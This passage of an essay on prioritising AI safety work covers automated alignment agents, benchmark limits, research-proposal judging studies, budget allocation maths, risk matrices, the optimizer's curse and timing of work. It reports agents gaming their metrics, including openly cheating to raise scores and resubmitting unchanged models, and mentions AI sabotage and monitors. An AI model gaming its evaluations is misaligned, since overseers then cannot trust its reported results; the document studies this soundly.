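The agents improved whatever the benchmarks measured, but they needed a benchmark to work from, which Chen and colleagues name as a limit of the approach. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test, although they could become dangerous in stronger ones.

A model that has learned not to deceive users in several situations may also be more honest in situations nobody has thought of. The methods did carry over to unseen benchmarks and larger models, but each unseen benchmark measured the same failure as the ones the agents had used. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The success therefore depended on already having several good measures of the failure, which developers lack when a failure is new.

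A developer could get better evidence by hiding one failure entirely from the agents, letting them work on nine others, and checking whether the hidden one improves. Even this would test only a failure that people already know how to recognise. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation of AI's failures from those of past generations, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. Both would shorten the time a new failure goes unmeasured, but the second needs someone to notice the failure first.

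The worst outcome may be a method that seems to work but doesn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes this from sabotage by the AI and from a failure to find any solution. The paper argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results may contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. The developer would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model.

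A mitigation that probably works can still increase risk if developers trust it too much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and a monitor would catch 90% of such failures, which leaves a 1% risk of an uncaught failure. A new training method has an 80% chance of removing the failure completely. If the developer uses it and keeps the monitor, the risk falls to 0.2%. If the developer uses it and turns the monitor off, the risk rises from 1% to 2%.

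### Judging research before anyone does it

Where no benchmark exists, someone has to decide which research is worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can make that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 safety research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal on their own, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

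Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When researchers still held a preference with strong confidence after discussion, people outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. They report that only Fable 5 did better than chance could easily explain. One common mistake was favouring the proposal that best answered the question it had been written for, despite instructions not to.

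General ability did not seem to help much on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents' abilities. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which models have better judgement.

The test measures whether researchers agree with each other. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even the human figure does not show that experts can predict which research will succeed. Ten researchers from similar programmes could share mistaken preferences. They also worked quickly. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader calculated that each proposal received about ten minutes of reading and discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

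If we take the figures as accuracy anyway, we can see how much good judgement would be worth. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between a project that would prevent $10 million of harm and one that would prevent $2 million. Choosing by coin toss would prevent $6 million on average. A judge who is right 60% of the time would prevent $6.8 million, and one who is right 77% of the time would prevent about $8.2 million. The expert's advice is valuable, but it would still lead to the worse project almost a quarter of the time, even with the close calls excluded.

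A developer should be wary of letting one reviewer, human or AI, end a line of research. Discussion between reviewers seems worth the effort. Where a small trial is cheap, the developer may learn more by funding both projects for a month than by scoring them again.

AI reviewers can also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Under a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal the experts considered sound but recognised only 5.4% of the weak ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals. Because the verdict depends so much on the prompt's wording, a developer cannot treat it as an estimate of the project's chances.

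Good writing can also hide a weak plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take, but much worse at turning them into a specific approach. A manager who reads only the summaries would therefore see the AI proposals at their best.

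### The pull towards measurable problems

Agents that are good at raising scores but poor at choosing what to research will reduce the cost of measurable work much faster than the cost of other work. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of ag.ents' time and about $18,000. A developer that can buy progress at this price and show it on a graph has a reason to fund more work of this kind.

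Problems that are easy to measure should get more work up to a point, since some of them, such as deception and jailbreaks, are serious. But if agents can do most of this work, an extra human researcher adds less to it. That researcher may have far more influence by working on a problem that has no benchmark, or by building its first one. As measurable work gets cheaper, there is therefore reason to spend more money on agents and move people to problems without benchmarks.

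Chen and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each trial for those would be slow and expensive. Alignment could then improve more slowly than general capability, where feedback is easier to get.

A measure can also replace the problem it was meant to represent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents worked on alignment questions. The scores the agents tried to raise often failed to capture the intent of the question, and agents sometimes cheated openly to raise them. The work was hard to check because each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

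Chen and colleagues found less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, which could score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a method they reported. This shows that careful monitoring can keep a measure useful, although they note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The opposite mistake is to treat a project as important because nobody can measure it. Some projects are hard to measure because the problem is new, and others because the plan is vague. A team without a benchmark can still write down what it expects to find in six months and which result would persuade it to stop.

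### Safety scores and general capability

A real improvement on a safety benchmark may not come from safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many models and found that scores on a large share of safety benchmarks rose with general capability. For instance, a more capable model knows more facts, so it may do better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. They warned that developers could present general capability gains as progress in safety.

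More recent results show that not every safety measure behaves this way. On TASTE, for example, two of the most capable models did hardly better than chance. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused fewer dangerous requests than its predecessors. General progress cannot explain the improvement that Chen and colleagues found, because they compared each small model with itself before and after brief training, without help from a stronger model.

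A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, fewer patients come to harm, whatever the cause. But the developer should leave that benefit out when it estimates its safety team's influence, because it would have happened anyway. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a truthfulness test, up from 60% for the old one, and would have scored 77% without the team's work. The team contributed three of those 20 points. To measure that contribution, the developer has to train or run the new model with and without the team's work, which takes computing power it could have used for another mitigation.

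## How to divide a safety budget between risks

Once a developer has estimated its influence over each risk, it can tell where the next month of work would do the most good. Dividing a whole year's budget is harder because each month of work on a risk usually makes the next month of work on it less useful.

The developer can test a division by imagining one month of work moved from one risk to another. The move is an improvement if that month would prevent more harm when spent on the second risk than on the first. When no such move helps, the last month spent on each funded risk prevents the same amount of harm.

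In symbols, let Rᵢ(xᵢ) be the harm that xᵢ months of work remove from risk i. If every risk has diminishing returns, the best division satisfies two conditions for some number λ:

R′ᵢ(xᵢ) = λ for every risk that gets work

R′ᵢ(0) ≤ λ for every risk that gets none

R′ᵢ is the marginal effect of work on risk i, and λ is what the last month of work achieves on each risk that receives any. A risk gets nothing if even its first month would achieve less than λ. The conditions equalise only the value of the last month. The amounts of work and the residual risks can still differ greatly, so a very large risk may remain very large even under the best possible division.

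### Three risks and 100 months of work

Suppose that a developer has 100 engineer-months to divide among three invented risks. Risk A is an unlikely catastrophe that researchers barely know how to prevent, B is a moderate risk, and C is a common fraud that filters stop fairly well. Returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, so each doubling of the work on a risk removes the same share of it. The harm removed by one more month is then:

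H × k / x

For each risk, H is the expected harm, x is the number of months of work so far, and k is the responsiveness. Doubling the work removes about 2% of the risk when k is 0.03 and about 28% when k is 0.4. For the last month of work to reduce expected harm equally across risks, x must be proportional to H × k.

| Risk | Expected harm | Responsiveness | Harm × responsiveness | Share by harm alone | Share by the rule |
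|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 million | 0.03 | 30 | 87% | 50% |
| B | $100 million | 0.1 | 10 | 9% | 17% |
| C | $50 million | 0.4 | 20 | 4% | 33% |

Under the rule, the last month of work on each risk removes $0.6 million of harm. If the developer divided its work by harm alone, the last month on A would remove about $0.3 million of harm, while one more month on C would remove about $4 million. In total, dividing by harm alone would remove $31 million less harm than the rule.

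The answer changes if returns are constant. Suppose that 100 months of work would remove 3% of A, 10% of B or 40% of C, and that every month contributes equally. Each month then removes $0.3 million of harm from A, $0.1 million from B or $0.2 million from C, so the developer should spend all 100 months on A.

The division is also sensitive to the estimates of responsiveness, which are mostly guesses. If A's responsiveness is really 0.01, its product falls from 30 to 10, and the best shares become 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C. A threefold error in one estimate therefore misplaces a quarter of the budget. But that mistake costs only about $5 million, much less than ignoring responsiveness altogether.

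Other people's work also counts towards x. Suppose other companies have already spent 60 months on C and none on A or B. With the developer's 100 months, the total is 160, and C's ideal third of that is about 53. C already has more than that, so the developer should divide its whole budget between the other two, with 75 months for A and 25 for B. The last month on either removes $0.4 million, while the developer's first month on C would remove only $0.33 million.

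The logarithm is unreliable at the extremes. It makes the first month of work on any risk infinitely valuable, so every untouched risk gets some work, even though there may be nothing useful to do about it. At the other end, multiplying the work on C by 12 would eliminate risk C, and further work could achieve nothing.

### Mitigations that overlap

The example treats each month as work on a single risk, but one mitigation can reduce several. If the developer protects its model's weights better, thieves are less likely to obtain the model for any purpose. Suppose a month of this work removes $0.3 million of harm from A, $0.2 million from B and $0.25 million from C. The total of $0.75 million is more than the $0.6 million removed by the final month of work elsewhere. But if three teams each counted only their own risk, they would all reject the project. So the developer should list possible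 mitigations and add up the harm each would remove across all the risks.

Murray and colleagues suggest looking for bottlenecks, the steps that a path to harm depends on. If one ability of an AI model makes a set of paths possible, the developer can focus its mitigation on that ability.

Adding up the benefits of separate safeguards doesn't work when they protect against the same harm. Suppose a model's refusal training misses 20% of dangerous requests, and a separate monitor misses 10% of those that get through. Together they miss 2%. Halving the refusal training's misses would stop another 1% of dangerous requests, whereas without the monitor it would stop another 10%. So the value of improving one safeguard depends on how good the others are. Since the miss rates multiply, the next month of work should go to the safeguard whose miss rate it would cut by the largest proportion.

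This calculation assumes that the monitor catches requests that fooled the model as often as it catches others. If the same trick fools both, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%, and adding a third layer that works differently may be worth more than improving the first two.

Research projects can overlap in what makes them succeed or fail. Suppose two monitoring projects would catch the same attacks, and each has a 50% chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If both depend on the model writing out its reasoning honestly, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance is only 50%. Scoring each project separately would miss this difference. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list fails to maximise the benefit when the projects' uncertain effects are correlated.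 Cox recommends choosing the whole set of projects together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

### Extinction risks

Humanity has to survive every extinction risk, so the chances of surviving each one also multiply together. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the first probability to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%. Raising the second to 80% makes it 3.2%, although the improvement is eight times as large in percentage points.

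In one mathematical model, s is the probability of surviving a given risk, and each dollar spent on that risk raises s by a. The next dollar raises the probability of surviving all the risks by a fraction a/s of its current value. Money should therefore go first to the risk with the highest a/s. As s rises for that risk, its ratio falls until it equals that of another risk, and from then on the two share the money. The best plan can therefore spread money over several risks, even though each dollar spent on a given risk always adds the same amount to its s.

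Elga and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 2,072 people in the United States, asking each to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks where money helped more, but not enough to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Showing them how many times larger each survival probability would become did not help. The participants were members of the public, so people who set budgets for a living might do better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its overall chance of survival, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one.

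If a developer considers each extinction risk fairly small, multiplying the survival probabilities makes little difference. In an online discussion of the study, Elga calculated that if the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. When every risk is below 10%, a developer can add up the reductions, as in the example with A, B and C.

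### Fixed costs and specialised staff

A developer often has to fund a project completely or not at all. Suppose it has ten months left and can choose among three projects. One takes six months and removes $9 million of harm, and the other two take five months each and remove $6 million each. The first removes more harm per month, $1.5 million compared with $1.2 million, but it leaves only four months, which is too little time for either of the others. The two shorter projects fit in the ten months and together remove $12 million.

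Such cases matter less when the budget is large compared with any one project. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated many risks with independent, randomly chosen features. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the best possible reduction at every budget except the smallest, which covered very few risks. So for most budgets, a developer could start with this ranking and check by hand whether swapping the last few projects would help. The simulations left out interactions between projects, so the result does not apply to overlapping safeguards.

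The rule also assumes that any engineer can work on any risk. Suppose that 60 of the 100 months belong to fraud specialists who can work only on C. The other 40 months should be split between A and B in the usual ratio, which gives 30 to A and 10 to B. The last month spent on A then removes $1 million of harm, while the last month spent on C removes only $0.33 million. The developer cannot close this gap with its current staff, so its next hires should be people who can work on A or B. Moving one month of work from C to A would remove about $0.67 million more harm, so retraining a specialist would be worthwhile if it cost less than that per month gained.

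Computing power and delay don't convert freely into staff time either. A company may have spare computing power while its researchers are fully occupied. It then needs a separate λ for each scarce resource, and a project has to remove enough harm to justify everything it uses.

### Work that buys information

Some safety work removes no harm directly but helps the developer use the rest of its budget better. The value of information is the extra harm the developer can expect to remove by deciding with the information rather than without it.

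Suppose that A's responsiveness is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. The average is 0.03, so a developer that doesn't know which is true would divide its work as before, with 50% for A, 17% for B and 33% for C. If it learned that the value was 0.01, it would switch to 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C, and remove about $5.2 million more harm than with the original split. If it learned that the value was 0.05, it would switch to 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, and remove about $2.5 million more. The average gain is $3.9 million, and a month of ordinary work removes roughly $0.6 million of harm at the margin, so a study that settled the question would be worth about six of the 100 months.

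A study is less useful if it might give the wrong answer, and it is no use for this decision if its result could not change how the budget is divided. For example, if all three harms were twice as large as the developer thinks, correcting the estimates would leave every share the same. The most uncertain number is therefore not always the best one to investigate. Murray and colleagues argue that a detailed risk model can help with this choice by showing where further evaluations would have the greatest effect.

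A small trial on a risk that seems hopeless can be worthwhile. If it shows that the risk is ten times more responsive to safety work than anyone thought, a large part of next year's budget can be moved to that risk.

### Risk matrices and scores

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends matrices to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, because matrices make it possible to compare and prioritise risks. The review covers ten techniques and places matrices at the stage of deciding whether a risk needs treatment at all, which is an easier question than how much work each risk should get.

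*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by almost a hundredfold if each step on the likelihood and severity scales covers a factor of ten.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose it counts likelihood as high above 50% and severity as high above $500 million. It rates a risk low if neither is high, and medium if only one is.

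| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $350 million | $140 million | Low |
| Second | 15% | $600 million | $90 million | Medium |
| Third | 60% | $150 million | $90 million | Medium |

A risk matrix can give the largest risk the lowest rating. Cox warns that when more severe risks tend to be less likely, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is a serious problem for AI developers, because catastrophes are much rarer than scams.

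Adding more levels to a risk matrix would help a little. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for a ten-level matrix of AI risks, with severities from marginal to globally catastrophic and defined odds for each level of likelihood. Cox also points out that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risks because they understand the categories differently, and clear definitions reduce this problem.

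Some organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. If each step represents a tenfold increase, multiplying is a mistake that can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On one such scale, a $10 billion disaster (severity 5) with a 0.1% chance (likelihood 1) has an expected harm of $10 million and scores 5. A $10 million loss (severity 2) with a 10% chance (likelihood 3) has an expected harm of only $1 million but scores 6. Adding the scores gives the right order, 6 against 5, because the scores work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing such scores with real quantities and probability distributions.

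Even exact values for each risk's likelihood and severity would not be enough to divide a budget, because neither measures how much the risk can be influenced. In Cox's 2012 simulations, decisions based on formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money.

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem long before AI developers did. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the agency compared the size of the environmental risks it was responsible for with the staff, money and attention it gave them. The agency found that its resources did not go mainly to the risks its own staff considered largest. This mismatch doesn't prove waste, since even in the three-risk example, risk A accounts for 87% of the harm but deserves only half of the work. To show that the agency had misspent its money, one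 would need evidence that moving some of it would have reduced more harm.

A developer can use a risk matrix to start a discussion and to spot risks that nobody has examined. Before assigning staff, the developer also needs at least a rough estimate of what another month of work on each risk would achieve, which the matrix doesn't show.

### The optimizer's curse

Replacing scores with estimates of influence creates a different problem, because the highest estimate in a list is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because the analyst overestimated it, and overestimation is often part of the reason.

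Suppose a developer compares ten projects, each of which would actually prevent $10 million of harm. Its estimates are typically off by $4 million in either direction (one standard deviation). On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about $16 million. The developer funds that project, which prevents about $6 million less harm than estimated, even though the estimates had no systematic error.

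The disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's results for equally good options. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations with 30.

The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

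The curse is weaker when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Average disappointment, in standard deviations | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
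| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the disappointment for a gap of one as 0.22. The correct figure is 0.54, so the optimizer's curse fades more slowly as the gap grows than they first thought.

Errors that all the estimates share do less damage than independent errors. In an example from the 2006 paper, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst chooses an option with a high estimate. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, choosing between them adds no bias. A developer that misjudges how soon powerful AI will arrive may make the same mistake about every future risk, which would distort their ranking less than separate mistakes would.

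The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of a decision's value will be too optimistic, but the decision itself can be perfectly good. If the estimates for different projects are all equally reliable, the project with the highest one is still the best bet, though the developer should expect less from it than estimated.

When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse does lead to bad choices. titotal's blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* simulated a choice among 30 charity projects, 15 of them well understood and 15 speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative projects had errors four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Choosing only among the well-understood projects saved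 nearly twice as many lives as picking the project with the highest estimate overall.

A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* mentions a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which similarly found that the option that looks best can be predictably worse than others if reliability varies enough. The commenter worried that this might apply to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is much more uncertain. A developer faces the same difficulty when it compares a tested scam filter with a theory about how future models will deceive people.

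### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the developer would have expected before the analysis, and to pull unreliable estimates further. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior expectation

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-understood projects, which gave them a weight w of 0.8, and 200 for the speculative projects, which gave them a w of 0.2. With a prior expectation of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-understood project and 50 for a speculative one. After this adjustment, the simulated decision-maker chose a well-understood project 90% of the time and picked the better of the two groups' leading projects 75%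 of the time, up from about 30%.

Shrinkage would also change the division among A, B and C. Suppose the developer has measured B and C fairly well, so their products of harm and responsiveness get a weight of 0.8, while the figure for A is mostly guesswork and gets 0.2. The remaining weight goes to the product the developer would expect for a typical risk, say 10. A then falls from 30 to 14, B stays at 10 and C falls from 20 to 18. A's share of the budget drops from 50% to 33%, while B's rises from 17% to 24% and C's from 33% to 43%.

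The result depends heavily on the prior expectation. If the developer had expected zero instead of 10, A would get only 20% of the work. Choosing between these figures from data would take a record of hundreds of past AI catastrophes, which doesn't exist. The weight is just as uncertain, because it depends on how much the true values vary as well as on the errors. If the speculative projects' true effects also varied four times as much as the others', both groups would get the same weight of 0.8. This could easily be true in AI safety, where most projects may achieve nothing and a few may prevent a disaster.

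A developer can also correct the same error twice. titotal reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. Applying the shrinkage formula as well would partly repeat that adjustment. GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse and believes that its close scrutiny of each programme already reduces the problem. titotal is not fully convinced, but accepts that a correction adds new sources of error and could make the estimates worse.

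The right size of the correction for extreme risks is very unclear. In a later post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal simulated an analyst ranking many possible threats to humanity, and the analyst hugely overestimated the top-ranked threat. One commenter objected that the simulated errors spanned eight orders of magnitude while the true probabilities differed only about a hundredfold, so the assumptions fully explained the result. titotal reran the simulation with smaller errors and a wider range of true risks, and the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. The objection is still a good one, because nobody knows either range. The simulation supports some scepticism about whichever risk tops a list of guesses, but it doesn't justify a developer dividing its estimate for AI by any particular number.

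A simpler safeguard is to have a second team assess the leading project with new evidence and without seeing the first estimate. The luck that put the project in first place then won't inflate the second estimate. The unseen benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose. The safeguard takes up the second team's time, and it fails if both teams rely on the same mistaken theory.

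### Spreading the effort

A developer that distrusts its estimates may prefer to spread its work more evenly. How much harm reduction it would give up by doing so depends on which way the estimates are wrong. The next table shows how much less harm each of three fixed divisions would remove than the best division, for three possible values of A's responsiveness.

| True responsiveness of A | Loss from 50%, 17%, 33% | Loss from equal thirds | Loss from dividing by harm alone |
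|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $5 million | $2 million | $47 million |
| 0.03 | none | $5 million | $31 million |
| 0.09 | $16 million | $45 million | $13 million |

Splitting the budget into equal thirds gives up little risk reduction if A is less responsive than the developer thought, but a lot if A is more responsive. An even split therefore isn't neutral, because it favors the assumption that the largest risk is hard to reduce.

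Uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread work evenly. If the three values in the table are equally likely, A's average responsiveness is 0.043, and the division that removes the most expected harm gives A 59% of the work, more than the original 50%. Shrinkage would lower A's share instead, because it assumes that a high, unreliable estimate is probably too high. The developer therefore has to ask where its figure for A came from. The figure is more likely to be too high if it stood out from a long list of guesses than if the developer had already decided to study that risk.

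The better argument for spreading the budget across risks is diminishing returns, which the rule already includes. Even if returns were constant, a developer might still work on several risks, for instance to reduce the chance that a whole year's work achieves nothing, or to learn from several projects at once.

A developer could also limit how much any single argument can move the budget. A comment on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes a description of "cluster thinking", a style of reasoning Karnofsky has defended. Under it, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising. With such a limit, the developer could not lose its whole budget to one mistaken calculation. But if the extreme claim were true, the limit would leave the most important work badly understaffed.

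A limit of this kind also gives teams less reason to exaggerate, because a higher estimate brings only a few more engineers. If the project with the highest estimate got the whole budget, each team would have a reason to exaggerate, and the errors in the estimates would no longer be random. But under a limit, a team with a truly exceptional project also gains less by proving it.

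## When to work on risks that have not yet arrived

A safety budget has to last for years, so a developer must also decide when to spend it. A month of work on a future risk might achieve more in 2028 than today, because researchers will know more about the dangerous systems by then, but it might also come too late.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives one reason to wait and four reasons to start early. The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and may then find that a different part of the problem was more important, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.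 Someone who started later could have avoided these mistakes.

The first reason to start early is course setting, or checking the direction of a large effort before it has gone far. A company that plans to supervise its models by reading their written reasoning should find out early whether that reasoning will keep reflecting how the models reach their answers. If it discovers a problem only after building five products around the method, changing course will be expensive.

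Self-improvement, meaning lasting gains in skill or efficiency, comes next. Suppose ten engineers could spend six engineer-months building a testing tool that would then save them two engineer-months every month. They would recover the time spent building it in three months, and putting it off for a year would waste 24 engineer-months.

Growth means using work now to get more work later. A senior researcher who trains four newcomers loses some research time but may gain several colleagues for years. Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth eventually levels off, though, and a group that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

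The last reason for starting early is serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must be done in order. Researchers may need to understand how a model represents a lie before they can build a detector and then test it on larger models. Hiring more people at the last minute would not shorten that sequence much. Ord is least sure of this reason, because examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

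Ord concluded in 2014 that people should do more indirect work over the next decade, such as recruiting and choosing priorities, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or direction was worth ten times as much then as later. These rough judgements relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

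Even on this view, some direct research has to come early. Ord accepted that it can show whether a risk is credible and can attract serious academics. One reader of the essay replied that people who only talk about research will attract others who like to talk about it, and that people also learn things from concrete work that they cannot learn from theory.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Another reader pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, someone working now would do a larger share of all the safety work in the 10-year case. The following year, Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into a calculation of whether an extra unit of safety work should prepare for AI arriving "soon" or "later". "Soon" meant that roughly human-level general AI would arrive within 20 years, by 2035, and "later" meant between 2035 and 2085.

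Almost everyone then thought that later was much more likely. But researchers in the 2030s and 2040s could still prepare for a late arrival, while only people already at work could prepare for an early one. The first model compares the direct value of the two kinds of work:

value of work for soon / value of work for later = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for soon and L for later. The probability of each case is p. The relevance of work done now is n, which is lower when nearsightedness is worse. The total work the problem will receive before people need the solution is r. It appears as 1/r because returns are roughly logarithmic, so one more unit of work achieves less when the total is larger.

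Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The last row belongs to the second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

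The median of 0.22 means that if AI arrived in one of the two periods, there was about an 18% chance that it would be the earlier one. The direct-value model gives:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So an extra unit of work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one for a late arrival, although the early arrival was much less likely.

That model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. The second model assumes the opposite. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and the growth comes entirely from earlier work, so adding 1% to everything done so far also adds 1% to the total at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The only remaining questions are how likely each case is and how much work it takes to add 1%, which depends on the work already done, h:

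p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

By this calculation, work for a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. A research field does not grow forever, and some of its growth comes from outside events, so the second model is probably too favourable to later work.

The estimates vary so widely that the medians give little indication of how sure anyone was. Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives 0.12 for the direct model, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. For the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Nobody necessarily held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually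 good project for one case could therefore easily be better than an ordinary project for the other.

The value of an extra researcher-year depends on 1/r, where r is the total work a problem will receive. When r is uncertain, the estimate should therefore average 1/r rather than r. If a problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average of r is 5,050, but the average of 1/r is the same as if r were about 198. Most of the expected value of an extra year comes from the possibility that few others will work on the problem.

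Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect the chance of a risk arriving early because preparing for it could make them look foolish. Preparing for an event with a 1% chance may be sensible, but 99% of the time the event won't happen. Managers would make this worse if they judged staff by whether their predicted dangers appeared.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

Suppose, for illustration, that soon and later were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same. The direct model would then give 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15, and the growth model would give 1 × 3 = 3. Both results would favour work for an early arrival. The growth model favours that work whenever the ratio of the probability of soon to that of later is above one-third, which means a greater than 25% chance that AI arrives in the earlier period.

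Some recent forecasts are well above that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. It also forecasts that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace even the best human AI researchers with AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

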